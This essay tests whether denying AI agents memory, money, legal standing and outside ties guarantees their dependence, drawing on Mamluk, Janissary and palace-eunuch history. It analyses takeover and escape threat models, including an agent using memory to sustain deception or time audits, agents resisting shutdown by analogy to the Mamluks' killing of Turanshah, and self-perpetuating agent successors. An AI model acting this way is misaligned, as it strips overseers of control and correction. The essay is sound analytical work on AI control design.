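# Can denying AI agents resources, memory and independent standing guarantee their dependence?

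## What is withheld from AI agents, and what dependence would have to mean

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Companies use agents to write software, file expense claims and update customer records, often with nobody watching the individual steps. An agent acts for a principal, the term lawyers and economists use for anyone who delegates work, such as a ruler, a company or a single user. Delegation has always carried the risk that the agent will use its position for other ends. One proposed remedy is denial, which means withholding lasting memory, money, legal standing and outside ties from an agent so that it depends on its principal. Rulers tried something similar with palace eunuchs and with Mamluks, soldiers they had bought abroad as slave boys, but several of those groups came to control the rulers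 they served.

### What an agent consists of

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps, reads the amount and vendor from each photo, and files the claim in the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

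An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training and normally stay the same while it works. In each session it also has a context window, which holds the instructions, the request and a record of what has happened since. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes how the model's text leads to action. When the model writes a sequence that encodes a function call, the surrounding software intercepts it, runs the tool (such as a shell command or file operation) and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues from there. Anthropic's Hannah Moran summed this up at a developer conference, where Willison (2025) recorded her definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop".

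Stored files hold whatever should outlast the session. They sit outside the model, and the software puts their contents back into the context when they are relevant, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. Credentials give an agent access to other services. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists API keys (long codes that identify a piece of software to a service), access tokens, one-time passwords and session tokens, some of which expire automatically. The model does not need to see these credentials. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, a separate proxy fetches the token from a vault and makes the call.

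The agent is this whole system, and Hugging Face points out that one model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools and memory. An operator can take away files, tools and credentials without changing the model, which makes denial look easy. But the operator cannot take away the weights and still have an agent, and whatever training put in the weights is present in every session.

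### Four things a design can withhold

Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT does without it in its temporary chat setting, which keeps no chat history. But an agent needs some memory to work at all. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the active conversation, stores that last for one session, long-term stores, and learned patterns of tool use. Denying an agent persistent memory means withholding the long-term stores. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives a reason to think this is feasible: an agent with internet access can look up almost anything public, but its own past is not on the internet, so its history is the easiest information to keep from it.

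Money is the second thing withheld from AI agents, though practice varies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. One of them, ChatGPT Agent, can shop on a website but needs the user's approval to pay. Perplexity's browser agent Comet does not require this approval and proceeds by itself once the user has started it.

Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. If an AI agent books a hotel room for a traveller, the traveller owes the hotel the money, and the agent could not sue for a refund. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the Restatement of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, under which a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, only an instrument of the person who uses it. An "AI agent" is therefore not an agent in the legal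 sense, though the vocabulary is still useful. Some legislators want to bar AI personhood by statute, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 US states with such bills since 2022.

Outside ties are channels to anyone or anything other than the principal, such as other customers, other AI systems or the open internet. Businesses set up HubSpot's Breeze agents to automate office work, mainly by acting on their own internal databases and tools. Staufer and colleagues call this a natural sandbox, an enclosure that limits what the agent can affect outside it.

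Privacy and security adequately explain each of these limits, and a product may have only one of the four. Denial in the full sense means imposing all four in order to make the agent dependent.

### Why having nothing should produce dependence

The satirical post *At the end of the day my slaves are just a tool* caricatures an old intuition through an ancient Babylonian slave owner, who is sure that his slaves will never run far because they could not survive alone.

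The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined dependence more carefully. One party depends more on another the more it cares about goals that the other can help or hinder, and less the more easily it can reach those goals elsewhere. An agent is therefore fully dependent when it can get what it needs or pursues only through its principal. Its outside option is what it could obtain by leaving. Denial reduces that option by leaving the agent with no savings to live on, no contract with a new employer, no contacts who might take it in, and no notes from which to build a plan.

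Withholding these things affects only half of Emerson's definition. He also makes dependence proportional to what the dependent party wants from the relation, so an agent that pursues nothing its principal supplies is not dependent, however little it owns. ("Wants" and "pursues" describe behaviour here and imply nothing about inner experience.) A soldier needs food and pay, but it is much less clear what an AI agent pursues. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents act out of self-interest, and doubts that financial rewards would change how they pursue their goals. If rewards don't influence an agent, the threat of losing them won't either. Showing that an agent is dependent therefore requires knowing what it is trying to get as well as what it lacks.

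The claim under test is that an agent without memory, money, legal standing or outside ties will remain dependent on its principal, and that this dependence will keep it loyal. People often also take the claim to mean that such an agent is safe.

### Dependent, loyal, harmless

Loyalty means acting in the principal's interest even when the agent would gain by acting against it. According to Kolt, the common-law duty of loyalty forbids a human agent to profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for other purposes. Loyalty is not the same as dependence or an inability to do harm, and the expense agent shows how the three differ.

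Suppose an agent keeps nothing from one day to the next, pays only with the company's card and can't reach any system outside the company. Its training rewarded it for the number of claims it clears, so it approves receipts that show clear signs of forgery, and the company loses money. This agent is dependent on the company, but it is not loyal and it does harm.

Now suppose the agent has its own bank account, its own records and a standing offer of work from a competitor, but turns down every bribe to leak the company's figures. It is loyal without being dependent. It still does harm if it obeys a manager who tells it to hide payments from the auditors. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, treats harm caused simply by following instructions as a risk in its own right.

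A third company rents an agent that works for anyone and would favour a rival's claims if it had the chance. The agent can only suggest categories for receipts that a clerk has already checked and paid, and the clerk may ignore its suggestions. It is neither dependent on the company nor loyal to it, but it can do almost no harm, entirely because it lacks the tools.

The distinction matters because some of the better arguments for withholding things are about preventing harm and have little to do with dependence. DeChant worries that an agent with a record of its past could keep up a complicated deception or learn when safety audits usually happen. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) opposes legal personhood partly because it could remove a restraint on AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Both arguments could be right even if deprivation never made an agent loyal.

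Loyalty can also make matters worse, depending on who the AI systems are loyal to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that even dictators today rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check and endanger everyone else.

### Dependence in the other direction

Reverse dependence exists when the principal cannot get what it needs except through the agent. Emerson's central point was that power belongs to a relation and not to a person, and that each side's power rests on the other side's dependence. Applied to a principal and its agent, his pair of equations reads:

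- power of the principal over the agent = dependence of the agent on the principal
- power of the agent over the principal = dependence of the principal on the agent

Denying the agent resources, memory and standing affects only the first line. It cuts the agent's alternatives, which raises the agent's dependence and with it the principal's power. The second line contains how badly the principal needs the work and who else could do it, and taking away the agent's memory or money changes neither. A company that has let its bookkeepers go and cannot close its accounts without the agent needs it just as much whether or not the agent has a bank account.

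Emerson also thought that unbalanced relations are unstable, and he listed four changes that move them back towards balance. The weaker party can come to want less from the stronger, or find another source. The stronger party can come to value the weaker one more, or lose its own alternatives. Denial blocks only the search for another source. Emerson was writing about people and groups, and an AI agent may not seek balance as a person might. But the two changes on the principal's side can happen without the agent seeking them. A firm brings about both when it likes the service, gives it more work and stops training replacements.

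According to research on delegation summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), agents who know far more than their principals become hard to monitor or override, which can also reverse the power relation. Principals depend on the companies that supply the underlying models too. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied ran on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so one outage or price rise could affect many principals at once.

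### What a guarantee demands

Anthropic says that its defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) "are not a guarantee", even together. That is the right way to describe measures that lower a risk. Saying that denying agents resources, memory and independent standing guarantees their dependence, or their loyalty, is a stronger claim, because that dependence or loyalty would have to survive the changes that any long-lived scheme will meet.

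Anthropic's engineers found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended tasks too early as its context window filled, so they built in resets. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, which made the resets useless. The engineers apply the same lesson to security. Giving an agent a token with narrow permissions relies on assumptions about what it cannot do with that token, and such assumptions become outdated as agents grow more capable. The engineers therefore moved the tokens out of the agent's reach. A guarantee of dependence has to rest on barriers like this, which hold however capable the agent becomes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the general point that an agent keeps changing after the principal has delegated to it.

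Principals also change, as when companies merge, administrators leave or rulers die. Many agents answer to several parties from the start. OpenAI's models, for example, take instructions from both developers and users under what the company calls a chain of command. An agent that relies on its principal for computing power and credentials depends on whoever controls them, and that could be a thief or a usurper. A guarantee of dependence therefore means little unless it specifies which principal it protects and what happens when control passes to someone else.

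People also push to loosen the rules themselves, usually because they want the agent to be more useful. If a scheme works only while everyone follows it, its proponents have to explain why everyone would. AutoGPT, an early agent, needed the user's consent for certain actions, and Kolt reports that its developers planned to relax this requirement gradually. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it. Anthropic notes that even when approval prompts remain, users sometimes stop paying attention to them.

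By this standard a single realistic case, in which an agent under full denial slips its dependence or acts against its principal, defeats the corresponding guarantee. It would not show that denial is useless. Someone who has to judge such a design needs answers to these questions, in this order:

1. How did slave soldiers without kin or property take power, and did any step require something that denial removes?
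2. Where did strict rules on palace eunuchs fail, where did they hold, and what made the difference?
3. Under what conditions does a dependent agent stay loyal?
4. If a design withholds memory, what persists between sessions anyway?
5. Can an agent do useful work and still have no money, legal standing or outside ties?
6. How far do people already depend on their agents?
7. Would several overseers, payment or rights strengthen denial, or do better in its place?
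8. Which parts of the claim, if any, then deserve the word "guarantee"?

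## Learning from slave soldiers: how men without kin or property took power

For about a thousand years, rulers from Spain to Bengal staffed their armies with men they had bought. The Arabic word for such a man, mamluk, means "owned". A mamluk arrived from abroad as a boy slave, trained for years in his master's household, usually received his freedom, and went on serving the man who had bought him. His master counted on him having no relatives nearby, no land he could keep and nobody else to turn to.

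### How rulers made a soldier dependent

Medieval writers often mentioned individual slave soldiers but rarely described the system that produced them. *Slave Soldiers and Islam* (Pipes, 1981) reconstructs it from scattered evidence. Buyers preferred boys of about twelve from outside the Muslim world, who had already learned their own people's way of fighting but could still form new attachments. A recruit usually didn't know the language of the country he came to, and his social world was limited to his master and the other recruits. He converted to Islam and trained for five to eight years through contests, hunts and drill. Then he joined the army full time, paid only by his master. Good recruits were expensive. Qalawun, a later sultan of Egypt, was called al-Alfi, from the Arabic for "thousand", because he supposedly cost a thousand dinars.

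In Egypt, masters freed their trainees as a rite of passage, but Pipes thinks they did not intend to give up control. The freed soldier stayed because his rank, comrades and income had all come from his master.

That income was an iqta', the right to collect the taxes of a piece of land in return for service. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, explains why it did not become the holder's property. A commander might hold between one and ten villages, but he lived in Cairo, far from them. The state could revoke his grant, and it moved holders from plot to plot so that they would not build up local support. The holder's sons could inherit neither the land nor his rank, since they had been born free and Muslim and only an imported slave could become a Mamluk. Some served in auxiliary units on poorer land, and others became scholars or clerics.

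The scheme resembles withholding money, legal standing and outside ties from an AI agent, but it had no equivalent of withholding memory. A Mamluk remembered who had bought him and what people had promised him, and such memories played a part in the Egyptian coup of 1250. We can therefore learn from this history what may happen when a ruler withholds the other three, but not whether a design that relies on forgetting would work.

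According to Pipes, a dynasty typically turned to slave soldiers two or three generations after its founding, when the troops that had brought it to power became unreliable. Its subjects mostly kept out of the army. Mercenaries fought for pay and could go home, whereas a ruler could pick slaves one by one and train them to his purposes. Rulers also feared their own relatives. Pipes quotes a verse from a medieval book of advice for kings: "One obedient slave is better than three hundred sons", because sons desire their father's death. David Ayalon, the historian whose research Pipes built on, called the Mamluks "a one-generation nobility". According to Blaydes, Ayalon thought the purpose was always to stop powerful men from using their positions to favour their families.

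### Samarra, 861

The caliph al-Mu'tasim, who ruled the Abbasid empire from 833 to 842, bought Turkish soldiers and moved his capital upriver from Baghdad to Samarra. There he and his successors lived surrounded by these soldiers, who had a near monopoly of force at court.

The Turks obeyed al-Mu'tasim but, by Pipes's account, not his son al-Wathiq. Pipes thinks awe of the father and personal loyalty to him had kept the soldiers in check, and that neither passed to the son. He sees the same pattern in Egypt and Morocco.

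Another son, al-Mutawakkil, became caliph in 847. Two of his sons were rivals, each backed by a faction, and he fell out with the elder, his heir al-Muntasir. One night in December 861, the caliph insulted al-Muntasir in front of his drinking companions and kept drinking until he was senseless. After the prince left, the Turkish commander Bugha the Younger ordered most of the remaining courtiers out. Turkish officers then killed the caliph in his palace, and al-Muntasir took the throne. *Incipient Decline*, by the historian al-Tabari, describes these events from within his own lifetime, often using first-hand reports.

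The officers needed weapons, access to the palace and a prince who would benefit. The caliphs had given them the first two, and they found a prince because of al-Mutawakkil's quarrel.

The guard was united enough to remove a ruler but could not agree on what should come next. In 865 the officers split when Bugha and his ally Wasif went to Baghdad with one caliph and the rest of the army chose another. In 868 a caliph had Bugha executed. The translator's foreword to al-Tabari's *The Crisis of the 'Abbasid Caliphate* therefore simplifies a little when it attributes the murders of three more caliphs within about eight years to the same group of officers. One of the three, al-Muntasir, died after six months as caliph, and poison is only a suspicion.

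Samarra is also a poor test of denial, because some of these soldiers had families in service. Musa, son of the commander Bugha the Elder, entered the caliph's service with his father and took over his offices in 862. Wasif's son also inherited his father's position. Someone who favours strict denial could fairly reply that the caliphs never imposed it. That reply is weaker in the Egyptian case.

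### Egypt, 1249–1250

Al-Salih Ayyub belonged to the Ayyubids, the dynasty Saladin founded. Before he won Egypt, his army deserted him on campaign and a cousin imprisoned him at al-Karak, in present-day Jordan. One of his Mamluks and his concubine Shajar al-Durr, who was also a slave, shared his imprisonment, and other Mamluks stayed at al-Karak until his release. According to Levanoni's *Shajar al-Durr*, he responded to this experience as sultan by trusting only his Mamluks, buying Turkic boys in great numbers and giving them high military posts.

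The Ayyubids, like other Muslim rulers of the time, normally mixed soldiers of different origins to keep the army balanced and loyal. Al-Salih dropped this safeguard when he formed his new regiment, the Bahriyya, whose men shared a homeland, a language and their training, and had no one else in Egypt. As a result, the measures that tied each man to al-Salih also produced corps solidarity, the loyalty that members of an isolated group owe to one another.

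He also met only top officials in person, and everyone else went through courtiers. He died on 22 November 1249, while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was advancing through the Nile delta. Because so few people saw him, Shajar al-Durr (by now his wife), the eunuch in charge of his Mamluks, and a commander named Fakhr al-Din could pretend he was still alive. They sent out orders under a forged signature, as El-Merheb (2024) recounts in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*. The sultan's deputy in Cairo, Husam al-Din, followed these orders but became suspicious and traced the handwriting to one of the sultan's servants. The state officially continued to obey the dead sultan for about seven weeks.

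Al-Salih had told Husam al-Din not to bring Turanshah, al-Salih's son, to the throne. Husam al-Din sent for Turanshah anyway, to keep Fakhr al-Din from seizing power. The palace group also sent for him. Levanoni thinks that Shajar al-Durr and the Mamluks wanted a sultan who would depend on them, because a new ruler normally brought his own soldiers and favourites, who displaced the old ones.

Turanshah reached Egypt in February 1250, shortly after Fakhr al-Din had died in battle. In April the Egyptian army destroyed the retreating crusaders and captured Louis, and the Mamluks played the leading role. Turanshah then gave the main offices to companions from Hisn Kayfa, the distant province he had governed. He had promised Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya, but did not hand it over. He sent Shajar al-Durr threatening letters demanding money and jewels. When drunk, he sliced the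 tops off candles with his sword and said he would do the same to the Bahriyya. He also dismissed Husam al-Din and other free-born commanders, who might have protected him.

The Mamluks' dependence helps to explain why they killed Turanshah instead of leaving. Husam al-Din later retired to Syria, where another Ayyubid ruler gave him a generous income. But a Mamluk who fell from favour had no home to go back to and no land that the sultan couldn't take away, so a change of master threatened everything he had. This is an inference about their motives, but it fits what Aqtay told the captive Louis, that they had struck before Turanshah could purge them.

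On 2 May 1250, after a banquet in the army camp, a Bahriyya officer named Baybars struck Sultan Turanshah with a sword, wounded him slightly and ran. Turanshah shouted that the Bahriyya had done it. Now that he had accused them, they had to kill him. He took refuge in a wooden tower, which they surrounded and threatened to burn. He called to his other troops for help and offered to give Aqtay Alexandria after all. Then he ran for the Nile, and Baybars killed him.

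Besides the Bahriyya, the camp held Husam al-Din's cavalry and that of the halqa, another elite regiment. In the best-known account, by Husam al-Din's friend Ibn Wasil, the free commanders rode towards the tower but stopped when messengers told them, falsely, that the sultan was already dead. A second chronicle, which El-Merheb tentatively attributes to Ibn al-Khazraji, describes 23 conspirators, including influential members of the old sultan's entourage. There, halqa sergeants calm the soldiers who want to intervene, and Husam al-Din shows no interest in helping. El-Merheb suspects a joint plot, partly because the victors agreed so quickly on how to share power. Ibn Wasil also had an obvious reason to protect Husam al-Din, his patron. In both accounts, the Bahriyya went unopposed only because the other troops chose not to fight.

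The killers made Shajar al-Durr sultan rather than one of themselves. She signed decrees as the mother of al-Salih's son Khalil, who had died at three months. After more senior men refused to be commander, the killers chose Aybak, a middle-ranking Mamluk, and she married him. The caliph in Baghdad wrote that if Egypt had no man fit to rule, he would send one. When the Ayyubids recovered Damascus in July, Aybak replaced her as sultan. As opposition grew, the Mamluks gave the throne to an Ayyubid child. They removed this last figurehead only after defeating his relatives in 1253.

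Aybak had meanwhile collected Mamluks of his own. When Shajar al-Durr had him murdered in 1257, they backed his former wife, who killed Shajar al-Durr three days later, and the next sultan, Qutuz, came from their ranks. From then on Mamluks bought and trained the next generation of Mamluks, so no outside principal could cut off the supply or change the training. Beaumont (2004) quotes the historian Winslow Clifford: "Violence was never the true cement of the early Mamluk state." Clifford thought that the Mamluks held it together by sharing resources and rotating power, which meant that these agents could run Egypt without an Ayyubid sultan.

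None of these steps required relatives in Egypt, inherited land or a secure legal status. The sultan had provided the weapons, the training and the access. Whether a soldier was legally slave or free hardly mattered. Pipes estimates that masters freed their soldiers in about half of the systems he compared, and Iltutmish, who ruled Delhi from 1211 to 1236, produced his certificate of freedom only when opponents challenged his right to rule. The plotters did need allies, but they found them among the people they had to work with anyway in the palace and the officer corps.

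Slaves in civilian government depended on their master just as completely as slave soldiers did, yet Pipes finds that they almost never threatened him, because they had no corps of armed men behind them. Whether slaves threatened a ruler seems to have depended more on the armed force he gave them than on what he denied them.

### How the Mamluks got round the ban on inheritance

The Mamluks kept the one-generation rule after they took power, but individual commanders looked for ways around it. Not all slave soldiers in Egypt lacked kin, either. Broadbridge notes that some Mamluks had their families brought to Cairo as free people by the same merchants who had sold them. The first Mamluk rulers and their rivals also tried to marry into existing dynasties or found new ones.

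The most popular way round the rule was the waqf, an Islamic religious endowment. Blaydes describes how it worked:

1. A commander returned his iqta' to the army office.
2. He bought the same land back from the treasury as private property, with a judge's approval.
3. He turned the property into an endowment, for instance for a religious institution, since the state could confiscate private land but found it much harder to touch an endowment.
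4. He named his descendants as administrators and wrote payments to them into the deed.

Each party had a reason to cooperate. The commander provided for his children, the clergy gained institutions and income, and some judges took bribes. But every endowment left less land for paying soldiers.

Blaydes measures the effect with two land surveys, from 1376 and 1480. The unit is the feddan, then about 0.64 hectares. For each kind of holding, the lower figure counts only villages listed under that kind alone. The upper figure also counts the full area of villages listed under that kind and others.

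| Land listed as | 1376 (feddans) | 1480 (feddans) |
|---|---|---|
| Iqta' | 692,027–834,203 | 65,253–822,975 |
| Waqf | 76,345–143,052 | 161,645–806,312 |
| The sultan's own land | 248,929–283,970 | 25,294–94,343 |
| Bureau paying the Royal Mamluks | 1,611–3,846 | 336,450–393,622 |
| State treasury | no figure | 124,608–143,191 |

Land listed only as iqta' fell by more than nine-tenths, from 692,027 to 65,253 feddans, while the upper bound for iqta' land hardly changed. Most of the villages had become mixed holdings, and the surveys do not give the shares within them, so these figures cannot show how much land the soldiers lost. Waqf land certainly grew, since its lowest figure for 1480 is above its highest for 1376, and the sultan's own land shrank by at least 60 percent.

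Blaydes concludes that insiders were gradually taking state land for their families. The last two rows of the table complicate this conclusion. By 1480 at least 460,000 feddans belonged to the treasury and to the bureau that paid the sultan's own troops, the Royal Mamluks. Blaydes links the growth of these offices to the loss of iqta' land, which forced the state to pay some soldiers monthly wages. But land that moved between state offices had not passed into private hands, so part of the decline in the first and third rows may reflect a new way of paying the army.

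The changes in villages' status fit gradual erosion better than wholesale theft. Blaydes followed 503 villages that had been purely iqta' in 1376. By 1480 about half combined iqta' with waqf, and another 18 percent had some waqf and no iqta' left. Big villages were much more likely to become mixed. The predicted probability was 0.16 for a village of 145 feddans and 0.84 for one of 8,000. Villages that passed entirely from iqta' to waqf tended to be small and far from water. Commanders apparently took parts of the valuable estates and could take over only the poorer ones whole. However, the model explains little of the variation, so much depended on things Blaydes could not measure.

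Blaydes discusses three other explanations for the sultanate's decline. The first is that holders of temporary grants had no reason to invest in the land. Blaydes replies that the state maintained the main canals and that the system had worked for a long time without a crisis. The second is the Black Death, whose worst wave struck Egypt in 1347–48, almost thirty years before the first survey. That gap is weaker evidence against this explanation than it looks, because plague kept returning and depopulation can take decades to ruin a tax base. The third is the loss of the spice trade after the Portuguese found a sea route to India. This came too late to explain the land figures, but Blaydes accepts that it probably contributed to the sultanate's final collapse, when the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517.

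The endowments show that soldiers still wanted to provide for their children despite the ban on inheritance, and that the most powerful did so at the state's expense, with help from the officials who should have stopped them. They do not prove that the ban destroyed the state.

### The Janissaries: what happened when the rules relaxed

The Ottoman sultans built a slave infantry of their own, the Janissaries, from the fourteenth century. They took most of the recruits as boys from Christian families inside the empire, converted and trained them, and at first forbade them to marry or practise a trade. These rules weakened over the sixteenth century. Janissaries married, obtained places in the corps for their sons and worked as shopkeepers and craftsmen, so they now had relatives, incomes and neighbours outside the sultan's service.

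The janissaries also removed sultans. In 1622, after rumours that Osman II wanted to replace them with a new army, they overthrew him and the rebels killed him. In 1807 they helped to depose Selim III, who had created such an army. Yet whenever they removed a sultan, another member of his family took the throne. In 1826 Mahmud II, having secured the support of the artillery and the religious leaders, bombarded the janissaries' barracks in Istanbul and abolished the corps.

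Pipes credits a run of highly competent sultans with postponing the soldiers' dominance by a century, to the late 1500s. The sultans therefore lost control at about the time the restrictions eased, but the easing may not have been the cause. In Egypt, a regiment under stricter rules had ended a dynasty within a year of its master's death. A Janissary with a shop and a son in the corps had much to lose from chaos and little to gain from taking the throne. He also had good reason to block military reform, and the corps did so for generations. Relaxing the rules may have made the soldiers less likely to seize the throne but more likely to resist reform. Two cases cannot settle this, because the Ottoman dynasty also had far more prestige than the quarrelling Ayyubids and could call on other troops.

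Mahmud's success fits Emerson's theory of power and dependence. He first made himself less dependent on the Janissaries by finding others who could do their work. Selim had tried the same thing without enough support and lost his throne.

### How often slave armies took over

Slave soldiers seized power in Samarra and Cairo, but Pipes does not claim that they almost always did so. He finds that men of slave origin headed Muslim governments more than fifty times, and women twice. Yet slave soldiers served in nearly every Muslim dynasty before modern times, often faithfully and for long periods, and Pipes knows of numerous dynasties in which they never acquired too much power.

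We cannot derive a failure rate from the figure of fifty. It counts rulers, and a single takeover such as Egypt's produced a long series of them. It also leaves out soldiers who controlled a ruler from behind the scenes, as at Samarra. None of these studies counts the slave armies that stayed obedient, and chroniclers had more reason to write about a murdered caliph than about a quiet garrison. The evidence supports only the claim that slave soldiers took power often enough to be a known danger.

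Pipes writes that military slaves who acquire power "inevitably use it for their own ends", and that they acquire it when a ruler buys too many of them too quickly and lets other forces decline. The corps usually obeyed the ruler who built it, then stopped obeying under his successor. Blaydes and Eric Chaney have described the power that rulers gained from such armies as concentrated but brittle. These failures show that such schemes cannot guarantee dependence, but they do not show that every scheme fails.

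### The coup as a lesson about AI

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a witty essay by Reed and Khan, retells these events as a failure of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. The Mamluks' schooling stands for training, and the revocable land grants stand for a limit on how much power an agent can build up. Turanshah's threatened purge is an attempted shutdown, which the agents prevent. Once the Mamluks recruit their own successors, they resemble AI systems that copy and improve themselves without human help. Reed and Khan conclude that "initial alignment is not a guarantee of enduring alignment", and that the Mamluks needed only competence and coordination in a crisis to win, not superhuman intelligence.

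Reed and Khan's outline agrees with the scholarship, as do their accounts of the Bahriyya's large part in the victory over Louis and of the figureheads after the murder, but several details differ. They say the training took 10 to 15 years, about twice Pipes's figure. They also say al-Salih died in Cairo while his soldiers were capturing the French king, but by El-Merheb's dates he had died more than four months earlier, and he had been with the army at al-Mansura. The Mamluks therefore won their greatest victory for his heir, whom they killed a few weeks later. Reed and Khan also present the coup as the work of the Mamluks and a few palace insiders, leaving out the free commanders who stood aside or joined in. If those commanders had resisted, the Mamluks' competence and coordination might not have been enough.

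The analogy is also limited. The Mamluks feared for their lives and positions, and their successors wanted land for their sons, but we can't simply assume that an AI agent has similar motives. Even so, people could come to depend on an AI agent the way the sultan came to depend on a single regiment, whatever the agent's goals.

Reed and Khan are wrong that the Ayyubids "took no precautions whatsoever", and this is their most important mistake for anyone designing such a scheme. They themselves describe two precautions, the bar on sons and the return of land at death. Levanoni adds a third, the custom of mixing troops of different origins, and this was the one that could have put another force between the Bahriyya and the throne. Al-Salih gave it up because the Mamluks had stayed loyal to him when everyone else deserted, which left his son without a check he would need.

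## Learning from palace eunuchs: where strict rules failed and where they held

Palace eunuchs help test Pipes's view that slaves without armed supporters rarely threatened a ruler, because eunuchs did very different jobs. Some commanded armies and some handled the ruler's documents, but most cleaned, cooked and waited on the ruler's family. None could father children, and most had started out poor, foreign or enslaved.

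### Why rulers trusted eunuchs

Chinese emperors kept many wives and concubines, and no other man could stay in the inner palace overnight. Eunuchs could do the heavy work there without casting doubt on whose sons the princes were. Rulers also expected castration to make a man dependent. Dale (2018) explains in *Inside the World of the Eunuch* that a common Chinese term for the operation meant "leaving home". A man who let someone cut his body had wronged the parents who gave it to him, and he could not continue their line. The court expected his relatives to disown him and society to shun him, which would leave him only his master. Anderson (1990) adds in *Hidden Power* that people commonly believed a man without sons would not seek office or riches because he had nobody to leave them to.

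Roman emperors banned castration within the empire, so most of their eunuchs were slaves brought from abroad. Later, Byzantine emperors put eunuchs in charge of armies, with experienced generals serving under them. Guilland (1943) points out in *Eunuchs in the Byzantine Empire* that a victorious eunuch, unlike other victorious generals, could not claim the throne.

The sociologist Coser (1972), in *The Alien as a Servant of Power*, explained this preference politically. Rulers who want more freedom from nobles and officials turn to people with no roots in the country. His cases were Jewish financiers at European courts and Christian converts in Ottoman service, and he had made a similar argument about eunuchs in 1964. But the ruler comes to need these outsiders more as he frees himself from everyone else.

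Rulers were right that a eunuch could not take the throne, and none ever did in Rome or China. They also guessed that a childless man would want nothing for himself, but many eunuchs proved them wrong.

### The late Roman court: power at the emperor's door

Hopkins (1963), in *Eunuchs in Politics in the Later Roman Empire*, asked why foreign-born slaves held so much power in an aristocratic society. Hammant Palacio (2023), in *Los eunucos en las cortes imperiales romanas de la Antigüedad tardía*, sets out his answer. Because generals had repeatedly seized the throne in the third century, Diocletian and his successors split up commands, shortened terms of office and turned the emperor into a sacred figure whom few people could approach. This made him safer but cut him off from the people he governed, so somebody had to carry messages in and out. He was hiding from aristocrats and generals,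 but eunuchs already ran his private rooms and could talk to him as they worked.

The chief eunuch, or grand chamberlain, came to influence who got an audience, and people paid him for it. In the fifth century Cyril, the bishop of Alexandria, wanted the court's support in a religious dispute. He gave the grand chamberlain 200 Roman pounds of gold, about 66 kilograms, and shared another 380 pounds among seven other chamberlains. Hammant Palacio compares this with the roughly 100 pounds each that two of the highest officials received.

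A person whom the chamberlain turned away could not easily find out why. When Julian, a cousin of the emperor Constantius II, failed to get an audience, Hopkins notes that he never really knew whether the chamberlain Eusebius had blocked him or the emperor had not wanted to see him. AI systems that filter what people see could create the same difficulty. The emperor had a similar problem, because he could not easily tell what his eunuchs kept from him. The *Historia Augusta*, a late Roman collection of imperial biographies, accuses eunuchs of altering the emperor's replies and of aiming "above all things, to keep knowledge from him" (quoted in Tougher, 2015, *Eunuchs in the East, Men in the West?*).

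Such accusations came from the aristocrats whom eunuchs kept out. Hopkins acknowledges that chroniclers may have used eunuchs as convenient explanations for events, but he also cites laws on the chamberlains' ranks and privileges and a surviving record of Cyril's gifts. He doubts that castration produced the greed and arrogance that writers complained of. Contemporaries made the same complaints about Jewish financiers at German courts, who were not castrated but were also close to the ruler, isolated from everyone else and easy to blame.

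Hopkins concluded that eunuchs helped emperors survive by acting as a counterweight to the aristocracy. They also remained easy to remove. Eutropius, a former slave, became the leading minister of the eastern emperor Arcadius in 395 and consul in 399. That year a rebellious general demanded his dismissal, and Arcadius exiled Eutropius to Cyprus. In 518 the chamberlain Amantius reportedly gave money to Justin, who commanded a palace guard, to buy the soldiers' support for Amantius's candidate for emperor. Justin became emperor himself and had Amantius killed. Roman chamberlains could control much of what an emperor heard, but they needed soldiers under someone else's command to decide who became emperor.

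### The Tang: eunuchs in command of the palace army

Taizong, the second emperor of China's Tang dynasty (618 to 907), kept eunuchs out of the top three ranks of office and limited them to palace duties. Xuanzong, who reigned from 712 to 756, ignored the limit on rank and made the eunuch Gao Lishi a general after Gao helped him defeat his aunt's faction. Gao also read incoming reports before the emperor did and settled the minor ones himself. Xuanzong reportedly said he slept soundly when Gao was on duty.

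An Lushan, a frontier general whom Xuanzong had trusted, rebelled in 755. The dynasty survived, but its emperors became wary of generals and sent eunuchs to supervise armies in the field. For some years a eunuch also commanded the Shence Army, a frontier force that had become the palace guard. Emperor Daizong had him killed in 770 and gave the post to a regular officer.

Daizong's son Dezong kept this arrangement until 783, when troops passing through the capital mutinied. He called for the guard and almost nobody came, because its commander had filled the rolls with tradesmen who drew pay without serving. About a hundred eunuchs and attendants escorted Dezong out of the city. He then put two of the eunuchs who had stayed with him in charge of the guard, and in 796 he made its command a permanent eunuch post.

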